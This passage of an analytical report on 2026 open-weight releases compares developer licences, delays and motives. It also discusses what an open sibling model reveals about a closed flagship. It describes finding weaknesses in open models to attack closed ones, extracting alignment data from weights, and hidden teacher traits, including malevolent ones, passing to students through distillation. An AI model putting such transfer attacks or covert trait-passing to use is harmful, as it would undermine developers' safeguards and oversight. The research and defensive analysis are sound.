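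Commercial motives could also explain the closure. The Decoder observed that Meta's enormous spending on data centres and researchers must eventually pay for itself. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* adds that closed models give a company more control over how it earns money from them. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for openness had depended on Meta not selling access to its models. Meta began selling access with Muse Spark 1.1, so releasing that model openly would have undercut its own product.

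Meta's two motives in April are hard to separate because both favoured closure. The reopening offers somewhat better evidence. Financial Express interprets the licence as a way to attract developers while stopping cloud competitors from profiting from Meta's research. The terms support this interpretation because they bring a company under Meta's control based on its total revenue, not on risk. If Meta had mainly worried about misuse, it would have had more reason to restrict who could download the weights or to require hosts to monitor their customers.

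A hosted period is also commercially useful because Meta can charge for a model while it is new and learn from how people use it. Downloaded copies send no usage data back to Meta. LLM Gateway describes the discounted tier of Muse Spark 1.2 as "training-eligible", which probably means that customers pay less in return for letting Meta train on their data.

Meta may have been sincere about safety despite its commercial motives. It spent time and computing power on extra safety training that no customer had obviously asked for, which may explain why the wait grew from a few weeks to nine. Wang also had a political motive for opening the model. He expects open AI to dominate the industry and wants its centre to remain in the United States, and he welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open.

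TechCentral.ie contrasts Meta's secrecy about Muse Wonder with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta has published no performance data for Wonder, so outsiders cannot judge how much more capable it is than Muse Spark Open, or whether that difference justifies keeping it closed.

In August, Zuckerberg described a new structure in which Meta's board determines whether each new model meets safety criteria that the board has approved, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. He wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him alone to decide how superintelligence develops. The board could slow a hasty release, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect its members. Meta's October announcement does not mention a board decision on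 Muse Spark Open.

Zuckerberg was less keen on the voluntary 30-day government review of new models that the Trump administration was introducing, because he considered 30 days a long time at the current pace of development. He preferred that laboratories give officials unfinished versions during training. His objection is reasonable for a model that a company wants to sell immediately, but much weaker for delayed weights. Officials could have tested Muse Spark 1.2 for 30 days while Meta was selling access to it, and still finished almost six weeks before the weights came out.

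## Mistral and the Chinese laboratories: which models stay open

Chinese developers were leading in open models when Meta rejoined the field in 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had been openly releasing their strongest models, not just smaller ones, and in August Alibaba released its largest model openly too. The French company Mistral did the same with Large 4 in October. But in November Alibaba kept its new flagship closed, and Z.ai started selling a model without saying when it would release the weights.

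### Mistral's return to open flagships

Mistral published its first models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, under Apache 2.0 in late 2023. Within days of releasing Mixtral, it offered a stronger model, an early version of Mistral Medium, only as a hosted service. In February 2024 it launched the closed Mistral Large, which it also sold through Microsoft's cloud.

Mistral's policy then wavered for nearly two years. The company published the weights of Large 2 in July 2024, but businesses needed a paid licence to use them commercially. It kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, though customers could install the model on their own servers under contract. This gave them much of the privacy of an open model, while Mistral still knew who had a copy. In December 2025 it released its biggest model, Large 3, openly under Apache 2.0.

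Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in October 2026, by the deadline it had set when it previewed the model, news.at reports. Cloud companies need a separate agreement to sell access to Large 4, which they did not need for Large 3 because its licence was Apache 2.0.

Mistral now releases its largest general model, Large 4, openly but limits a specialised variant to selected partners, including the security firm Orange Cyberdefense. OpenAI did the reverse with gpt-oss-safeguard, opening a narrow model while keeping its largest general ones closed. Mistral acknowledges that even the public version of Large 4 could make real attacks easier, and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. By Mistral's own measurement, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate among open models, though this figure doesn't cover versions that others retrain.

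### Alibaba's open sizes and closed Max models

Alibaba's Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open models, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. For most of Qwen's history, Alibaba released the small and medium models openly and sold the largest, called Max, only as a hosted service.

| Generation | Open weights | Hosted only |
|---|---|---|
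| Qwen2.5 (2024–25) | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Turbo, Plus and Max |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6 to 235 billion, and a 480-billion coding model | Max |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Up to 397 billion | Plus, a service built on the largest open model |
| Qwen3.8 (July–August 2026) | 2.4 trillion, the model behind Max | Extra features of the Max service |
| Qwen4 (November 2026) | Smaller models promised | Max |

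Some products with closed names use open weights. Qwen3.5-Plus was the largest open Qwen3.5 model with a longer context window and built-in tools added. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's hosted version, also uses the open weights and adds features for commercial use, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026).

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July and promised to open it soon (The Indian Express, *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3*, 2026). The full service began on 3 August, and Avcıoğlu (2026) reported in *Alibaba unveils 'largest, most capable' AI model Qwen3.8-Max* that the weights were due the following week. Alibaba published them late on 12 August, nine days after the full launch and 24 days after the preview. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses 95 billion at each step, and was the first Max model Alibaba had opened.

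Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released openly in August, may be the last open Max model for a while. According to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026), Alibaba previewed Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made it generally available on the 16th. It did not publish the weights. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had kept every Max model before Qwen3.8-Max closed, so the August release looks more like the exception. In its press release, Alibaba promises smaller open Qwen4 models "soon" but gives no sizes, licence or date, as TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) points out.

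Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max and open Qwen3.8-Max both have 2.4 trillion parameters in total, though Qwen4-Max uses fewer at each step, 71 billion. In Alibaba's own tests on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Qwen3.8-Max 69.3, but Moonshot's open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 75.5. These results suggest that keeping Qwen4-Max closed withheld very little coding ability from the public.

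### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

DeepSeek has been the most consistent of the Chinese developers in releasing its models openly. It published its reasoning model R1 on launch day in January 2025 and did the same with V4 in April 2026. Both have the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, host or sell the model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is larger than either of Alibaba's Max models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at each step, and can take in about a million tokens at once. Moonshot first offered it as a hosted service, then published the weights and a 47-page technical report on 27 July. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* says it reportedly performs on a par with Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest closed models. Even stored at four bits per parameter, K3's weights would take up about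 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill eighteen processors of the type that can each run gpt-oss-120b.

Moonshot has tightened its licence terms as its models have improved. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* describes the November 2025 licence as the MIT text plus a requirement that companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the Kimi name in their products. K3's licence keeps a similar rule. It also requires any business that sells access to language models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Meta chose the same revenue figure for Muse Spark Open three months later.

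Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October as a hosted service and on 4 November as a download, under similar conditions. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from its training data and reinforcement learning environments. The company did not want to push an open model to the "absolute limits" of offensive ability, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

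Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solved 81% of the problems on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The released model therefore failed twice as often. Moonshot had trained a version that was better at attacking software than the one it released, but the scores don't show how much of the lost ability further training could restore.

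Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after launching the model, as it had promised. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Z.ai dropped the MIT licence for this release and now requires a security review of providers with revenue above $10 billion. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was open from launch.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November and has set no date for releasing its weights. It says it will publish them "after completing necessary safety hardening", as quoted by Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.4*. People can use the model through a paid coding subscription, but not yet through Z.ai's regular API.

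GLM-5.4 also suggests that parameter count may be an unreliable measure of a model's capability. In most language models, text passes through each layer of the network once per step. GLM-5.4 sends it through one group of layers several times, reusing the same weights, so the model does more computation without getting larger. Z.ai claims that the model, which has 750 billion parameters, performs like one with two to three trillion. The company published no benchmarks to support this at launch, and Xataka cites an early independent test that took the model 431 minutes, against 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If the claim holds up, a rule based on parameter count would underestimate such a model by a factor of three or four.

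### How the five developers compare

The table shows each developer's position in late November 2026. The delay is the time from the full launch of the hosted service to the publication of the weights.

| Developer | Strongest closed model | Strongest open model | Months from service to weights | Licence of the open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Cybersecurity variant of Large 4, for selected partners | Large 4 | 0.8, from preview | Modified MIT; anyone selling access needs a separate licence |
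| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 0.3 | – |
| DeepSeek | None on sale | V4 series | 0 | MIT |
| Moonshot | None on sale | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.4 | Own licence; model hosts above $20 million a year need an agreement |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4, weights promised | GLM-5.3 | About 0.5 | Own licence; security review for providers above $10 billion |

When these companies have released a flagship openly, they have done so less than a month after its hosted launch. The wait was ten weeks for Muse Spark 1.2 and about a year for Grok 2. A few weeks of hosted use may reveal faults that the developer can fix before the open release, but it gives everyone else little time to prepare defences.

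The licences have changed more than the delays have. Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai all switched from standard licences to their own for their newest open flagships. People can still download the models, but large companies can no longer assume they are allowed to sell access to them.

### Safety, as the developers explain it

Safety is the reason developers give most clearly. Z.ai cites it for the delay to GLM-5.4, and Moonshot cites it for removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's position is at least consistent with the risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The order of GLM-5.4's release also makes sense on safety grounds. Subscribers get the model first, while Z.ai can still monitor and block them, wider API access waits for a safety evaluation, and the weights come last.

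In practice the first two stages overlap. Willison found that his subscription key worked with the interface that regular customers use, and he wrote a small program to call GLM-5.4 through it. Xataka is more sceptical and treats safety as the official argument for making people pay. Z.ai could respond by explaining what the hardening consists of and testing whether it survives fine-tuning. Xataka also reports that Chinese researchers have proposed making such hardening standard for all open models, which would probably require defining it.

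Alibaba's reason for keeping the Qwen4-Max weights closed is less clear, and its press release does not give one. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba added security measures to the model after a series of incidents raised concern about open weights, but stronger security on a hosted service does not by itself explain why the weights cannot be downloaded.

Alibaba could argue that Qwen4-Max is more dangerous than K3.1 Pro, even though the two code equally well, because Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. That would be a reasonable argument, but Alibaba would need to publish cybersecurity results to support it.

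### Revenue and competition

Outsiders tend to attribute the delays to money. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* observed in July that interest in Kimi K3 turned into paying customers while the model was available only through Moonshot's app and programming interface. Companies that can run a model themselves do not have to pay its developer for each request. Revolut, a financial technology company, has 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka, and it could not do this with GLM-5.4.

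Chinese developers' models are popular, but the developers have not earned a matching share of the money. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reports usage and spending on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text over a month last summer were Chinese, but Chinese models attracted the most spending in only seven of nearly thirty kinds of task. An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) expects open models to shift market share and future revenue away from American rivals, so some of the return may come later.

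Moonshot's revenue suggests that a company can earn money without closing its models. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, and it published K3's weights between those dates. The launch probably drove most of the growth, and a closed K3 might have earned even more. But few customers can run a model of that size, and Moonshot's licence requires larger hosts to negotiate with it. A company can apparently publish the weights of a very large model and still keep much of the income from hosting it.

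This makes Alibaba's decision harder to explain by revenue alone, since it could have used a licence like Moonshot's. Alibaba also charges less for Qwen4-Max than Moonshot does for K3.1 Pro ($4.50 against $10 per million output tokens), so it isn't using the closed weights to keep prices high. Alibaba hasn't said so, but it may want customers on its cloud, where everyone who uses a closed model has to go and where it can sell them other services.

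Competition with Moonshot explains Alibaba's openness in the summer better than its closed release in the autumn. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of K3's debut, and The Decoder thought it was probably trying to interrupt Moonshot's momentum. A closed model alone would have been a weak reply to a rival that had promised its weights. In November, Moonshot had again just published a flagship, but this time Alibaba responded with a closed model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* still named K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model late that month, so Alibaba had no clear lead to protect either.

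Competition probably encourages Mistral to release its models openly. The company says Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open model on Artificial Analysis's index, but acknowledges that open Chinese models score higher. A customer choosing purely on ability would choose another model. But Mistral can offer a European model that a bank or ministry can run on its own premises, and publishing the weights makes that offer more convincing.

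### Chips and governments

A shortage of processors can push a company toward releasing its models openly or toward keeping them closed. On 19 July Moonshot said that demand for K3 was straining its hardware and paused new subscriptions. Eight days later it published the weights, which allowed other companies to serve customers it could not. Moonshot had promised the weights before the shortage, so the shortage did not cause the release, but a company with too few chips can still benefit from openness in this way.

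The supply has since tightened. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot's usual six months between major models could stretch to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.ai has also missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Anthropic says it saw nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributes to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance.

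These are delays to the models themselves, and none of the sources links them to a decision to withhold weights. They could still influence such a decision, because a flagship that has to earn money for a year is more expensive to give away than one its developer will replace in six months.

Chinese state policy is less clear. In July officials met Alibaba, Z.ai and the technology company ByteDance to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). That month the state-run Global Times published a commentary, *Behind the open-source fight, China has already found solid footing*, praising open models as a source of Chinese strength. The US Treasury Secretary has also threatened sanctions if Chinese open models are found to be based on stolen intellectual property.

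Alibaba and Z.ai both attended the July talks, and both withheld a flagship's weights in November. Moonshot, which the report does not name among those present, published its flagship's weights. The talks may have influenced these decisions, but they did not produce an immediate ban, since Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max worldwide in August. Neither Alibaba nor Z.ai has cited government policy as a reason.

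Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted in the summer that China would not want its strongest models open if they became as risky as Anthropic's Mythos. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* quotes him while reporting a similar restriction on closed models, the American government's order that Anthropic block foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Alibaba has closed the weights of Qwen4-Max but still sells access to foreign customers from data centres in Singapore and Virginia. Beijing could later order Alibaba to end that access, which it can no longer do with Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max because their weights are already public.

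## What an open sibling reveals about the closed flagship

When a company publishes one model's weights, it also reveals information about its closed models, because models from the same developer usually have much in common. How much an outsider can learn depends on what the models share.

### What siblings have in common

The closest siblings share a base model, as Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Spark 1.3 do. Models that share a teacher, or that are teacher and student like Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer, are less closely related because each has its own weights.

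OpenAI has not said that gpt-oss shares weights with any closed model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, though, its tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous chemical, biological and nuclear material from gpt-oss's training data. If those filters missed some kind of document, gpt-oss and GPT-4o may both have learned from it.

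Companies can reuse the written rules and example conversations that teach a model which requests to refuse. A weakness in those examples would probably affect every model trained on them. Sibling models often have similar architectures, and anyone who downloads the open one can inspect its layers and experts.

### Do related models make the same mistakes?

Two models trained on the same data should share some weaknesses. If they do, a researcher can look for weaknesses in the open model, where experiments are cheap and private, and then check whether the closed model has them too.

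*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

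Models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only one of the two with architecture data. These effects are modest, but many models from the same company are not closely related. Llama 3.2 90B, which handles images, and the related text model Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement alone does not prove a relationship. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

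Accuracy mattered more than the developer on Helm. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors rose by about 13.5 points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

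κ compares two models' observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities they give to each answer option, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If observed agreement is 70% and expected agreement is 50%, κ is 0.4.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its band from other developers. They excluded siblings so that distillation wouldn't drive the result. Average similarity (κ) rose with accuracy, which shows that strong models resemble each other even when they come from different developers. So if a company keeps its sibling model closed, another company's strong open model may still serve as a partial stand-in for the flagship.

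*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But that measure exaggerates how similar the models are. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would miss each outcome by the same amount.

Sibling models resemble each other, which makes them unreliable graders of each other's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its small sibling, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against a key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% and Llama 51%. A developer that uses an open sibling to check its flagship's work is likely to miss the mistakes the two models share.

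### When a small sibling is a poor stand-in

An open model can reveal much less about a closed flagship when the two differ greatly in ability. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models pick the better of two replies, used reference answers to identify their errors, and measured how those errors correlated between models. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, and the correlation among three Gemini models was 0.40. The correlation between frontier models and open models of up to 9 billion parameters was only 0.07.

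The small models answered about 66% of the questions correctly and the frontier models roughly 90%, so most of the small models' mistakes were on questions the frontier models could answer. One of the small models was Gemma 2 9B, a sibling of Gemini. The 0.07 is an average over all the pairs, so Gemma may have been closer to Gemini than that.

A weak open sibling fails in many ways that the closed flagship does not, so a list of its faults reveals little about the flagship's. This is mildly reassuring for the company, but the protection shrinks as small models improve. Gemma 4 31B, which matched an older Gemini flagship on two tests, is probably a better guide to Gemini than Gemma 2 9B was.

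Outsiders can also estimate how similar two models are using only the text they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this with a file compressor. If two models write in similar patterns, their combined responses compress to a smaller file. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs whose writing differed more in structure tended to share fewer failures, after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, so the method could help someone choose among possible stand-ins for a closed flagship but could not show that any one of them is a good match.

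### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation can transfer more than the developer intends. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of random numbers, and filters out any reply containing anything but numbers. The experimenter then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, this student sometimes names the cat.

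Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer to the models' shared starting point. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, training it to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in roughly the teacher's direction. They found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested that explanation by varying what teacher and student shared. The experiments mostly used Pythia, a family of small research models, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much that preference typically rose in those students.

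| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

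A shared start therefore makes a very large difference, though it is not necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. A trait corresponds partly to a direction in a model's internal activity, and that direction best explains the number lists when it comes from the model that generated them.

Most open siblings differ from the flagship in size, so they can't share its starting weights. The table suggests that they would inherit little through ordinary training on the flagship's text. But developers often distil using the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. When Tang and colleagues did this, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and related pairs had no consistent advantage. However, their smallest model picked up little from larger teachers, and a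 flagship is always larger than its open sibling.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on off-topic data from a teacher set up to behave malevolently. The students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test prompts after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer that audits only a small trial run could miss a trait that appears in the full one. Dong and colleagues also saw traits pass between model families, though less clearly.

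Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to matter much. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also faded when the student received different standing instructions in the test than in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full retraining, but in a model of 160 million parameters, far smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model Nief and colleagues mainly used. Most of this research concerns harmless preferences, and nobody has shown how much of a real flagship's character its distilled siblings inherit. An odd habit in Muse Glimmer would be a good reason to look for it in Muse Spark, but it wouldn't show that Muse Spark has it.

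### What published weights disclose about training data

OpenAI describes the training data for gpt-oss only in general terms, as text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis from September 2025, used the weights to find out more about both gpt-oss and GPT-5. It ranked the tokens in the model's vocabulary by the size of their embeddings, the lists of numbers the model stores for each token. The non-English tokens near the top included Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites.

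The author then asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate about fifty of the Chinese tokens, four times each. GPT-5 translated about a third of them correctly every time and about two-fifths incorrectly every time. Because a model receives a token as a single unit, without the characters inside it, a correct translation suggests that the token appeared in its training data. Anthropic's Claude, which has a different tokenizer, translated them all correctly, so the phrases themselves were not hard to translate.

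A commenter objected that many things affect the size of an embedding, and that only controlled experiments could separate their effects. This weakens the ranking but not the translation test, which does not depend on why a token ranked highly. The source of OpenAI's phrases is less certain. Tokens that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub were more likely to be recognised, and GitHub hosts lists of phrases for moderators to block, so GPT-5 may have learned some adult phrases from those lists.

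OpenAI had made the token list public anyway, so the author mainly used the weights to find where to look. This disclosure about GPT-5 is minor, but an outsider made it within weeks of the release, and OpenAI could not undo it.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and Gu (2025) found that open models readily repeat examples from the later stages of their training, including safety and mathematics data. A base model trained on the recovered examples regained a meaningful part of the original's performance. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) instead uses the weights to select substitute fine-tuning data from a large collection of text. In some cases, a model trained on the selected data performed nearly as well as the original.

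Özcan and colleagues argued that weights alone are not enough to rebuild a model. That still holds for the enormous first stage of training, but these two studies suggest that competitors can partly reconstruct the later stages. If a company used the same examples to train its flagship, releasing the open model also reveals part of how the flagship was trained.

### Limiting what carries over

Researchers have found that some inputs that make an open model misbehave also work on closed models. Later work found that this is much less reliable than first reported and varies between pairs of models.

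A developer can reduce the overlap by training the open model's refusals separately, using different examples, ideally written by a different team. The gaps in one set are then less likely to match the gaps in the other. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, but this was not fully separate because the model kept whatever it had already learned as Muse Spark 1.2. Separate training costs more, and it can't remove weaknesses that come from a shared base model.

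The company can also withhold the classifiers that screen traffic to its hosted flagship. Someone who finds a weakness in the open model still has to get past a filter they could not examine, on a service that records their attempts. This works even if the two models are nearly identical. The company can still publish a different classifier for others to use.

Before releasing an open model, a developer can test whether its faults carry over to the flagship. The developer needs to collect failures from the open model, try them on the flagship, and do the same with failures from an unrelated open model of similar ability. If 30 of 100 failures carry over from the sibling and 12 of 100 from the unrelated model, the family connection accounts for roughly 18 of the 30. Comparing total scores, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o3, doesn't show whether faults are shared, because two models that each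 fail 10 of 100 tests might fail the same ten or have none in common. The developer can still retrain either model before release. It has to repeat the test whenever it launches a new flagship from the same base, since the open weights will stay as they are.

### Open siblings as research models

The same resemblance helps people who study AI safety. Outsiders can look inside Gemma, though not Gemini, and Google has built tools to help them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a large set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the internal activity at one point in a model, a long list of numbers that means little to a person, as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many entries respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a style of writing.

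Google trained the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 2's 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, and on selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Lieberum and colleagues explained that a full set costs too much for most researchers outside industry to train. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Gemma Scope 2 also adds tools for tracing how internal representations lead to the model's behaviour.

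Studying Gemma gives researchers direct evidence only about Gemma. They can use what they learn to predict how Gemini will respond to a prompt and test the prediction through the hosted service, but only Google can check whether Gemini uses the same mechanism internally. Google could make this research more useful by running some of those checks and publishing the results, without releasing any Gemini weights.

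Open models are also better for research unrelated to a closed sibling. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises scientists to use open weights wherever they can, and to be sceptical of conclusions drawn from closed models unless the research question requires one. One of its concerns is that closed models lack stable versions, and Kapoor and colleagues made a similar complaint.

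## Open safety classifiers and narrow tools from developers of closed models

Some of the models that companies publish are meant for a single job. OpenAI, Google and Meta offer open safety classifiers, which label text or images as allowed or not allowed under a policy. OpenAI also publishes a speech recogniser, and Google publishes medical models. Several of these tools are general models with some extra training, and they can keep their general abilities after it. Releasing them may therefore be harder to defend than their narrow purposes suggest, even though a tool for spotting abusive posts seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

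### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, fine-tuned from its two gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with the usual kind of classifier, which a company trains on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. That kind of classifier is not given the labellers' rules and has to infer them from the examples, so the company has to retrain it if the rules change.

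With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator supplies the rules in every request. The written policy goes in the system message, the part of a prompt reserved for standing instructions, and the post to be checked goes in the user message. The model first writes its reasoning about how the rules apply to the post, and the operator can read this reasoning. It then returns a label in the format the policy specifies, such as a 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a verdict with a short explanation. The operator decides whether to hide the post, send it to a moderator or do nothing.

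OpenAI wrote the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools. The guide recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early testing, and adding more policies to one request slightly reduced accuracy.

Suppose a forum for correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, bans help with unfinished games. A shortened policy might read:

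> Return 1 and the rule number if a post breaks rule C1. Otherwise return 0. C1: Do not ask for or give advice about a game in progress. Members may discuss finished games and how organisers catch cheats. If a post does not show whether the game has finished, return "review".

A member writes, "Move 23 in my league game and my opponent is waiting. Would you take the bishop?" The model should label this post 1 under rule C1, because a waiting opponent means the game is unfinished and the member is asking for advice. A classifier trained to detect hate or violence would not flag it. If another member asks only, "White to move, what would you play?", the position might come from a puzzle book or a live game, so the label should be "review". The organisers could later allow advice in friendly games by adding a sentence to the policy, and the new rule would apply from the next post onward.

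### Accuracy and speed

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with gpt-oss, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose approach they copy.

| Model | All policies labelled correctly | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
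| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (closed) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning mode (closed) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are low because the models had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if every label was right. If a model applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that really break the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

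F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The extra training raised the larger model's multi-policy score by almost 14 points, enough to pass GPT-5, but left it about six points behind Safety Reasoner. OpenAI therefore kept its best classifier closed, much as it does its best general models. The open and internal classifiers differed much less on the two public tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model also needs time and computing power to write out its reasoning, although OpenAI gives no timings. In its own products, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so users don't have to wait. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

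### Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2

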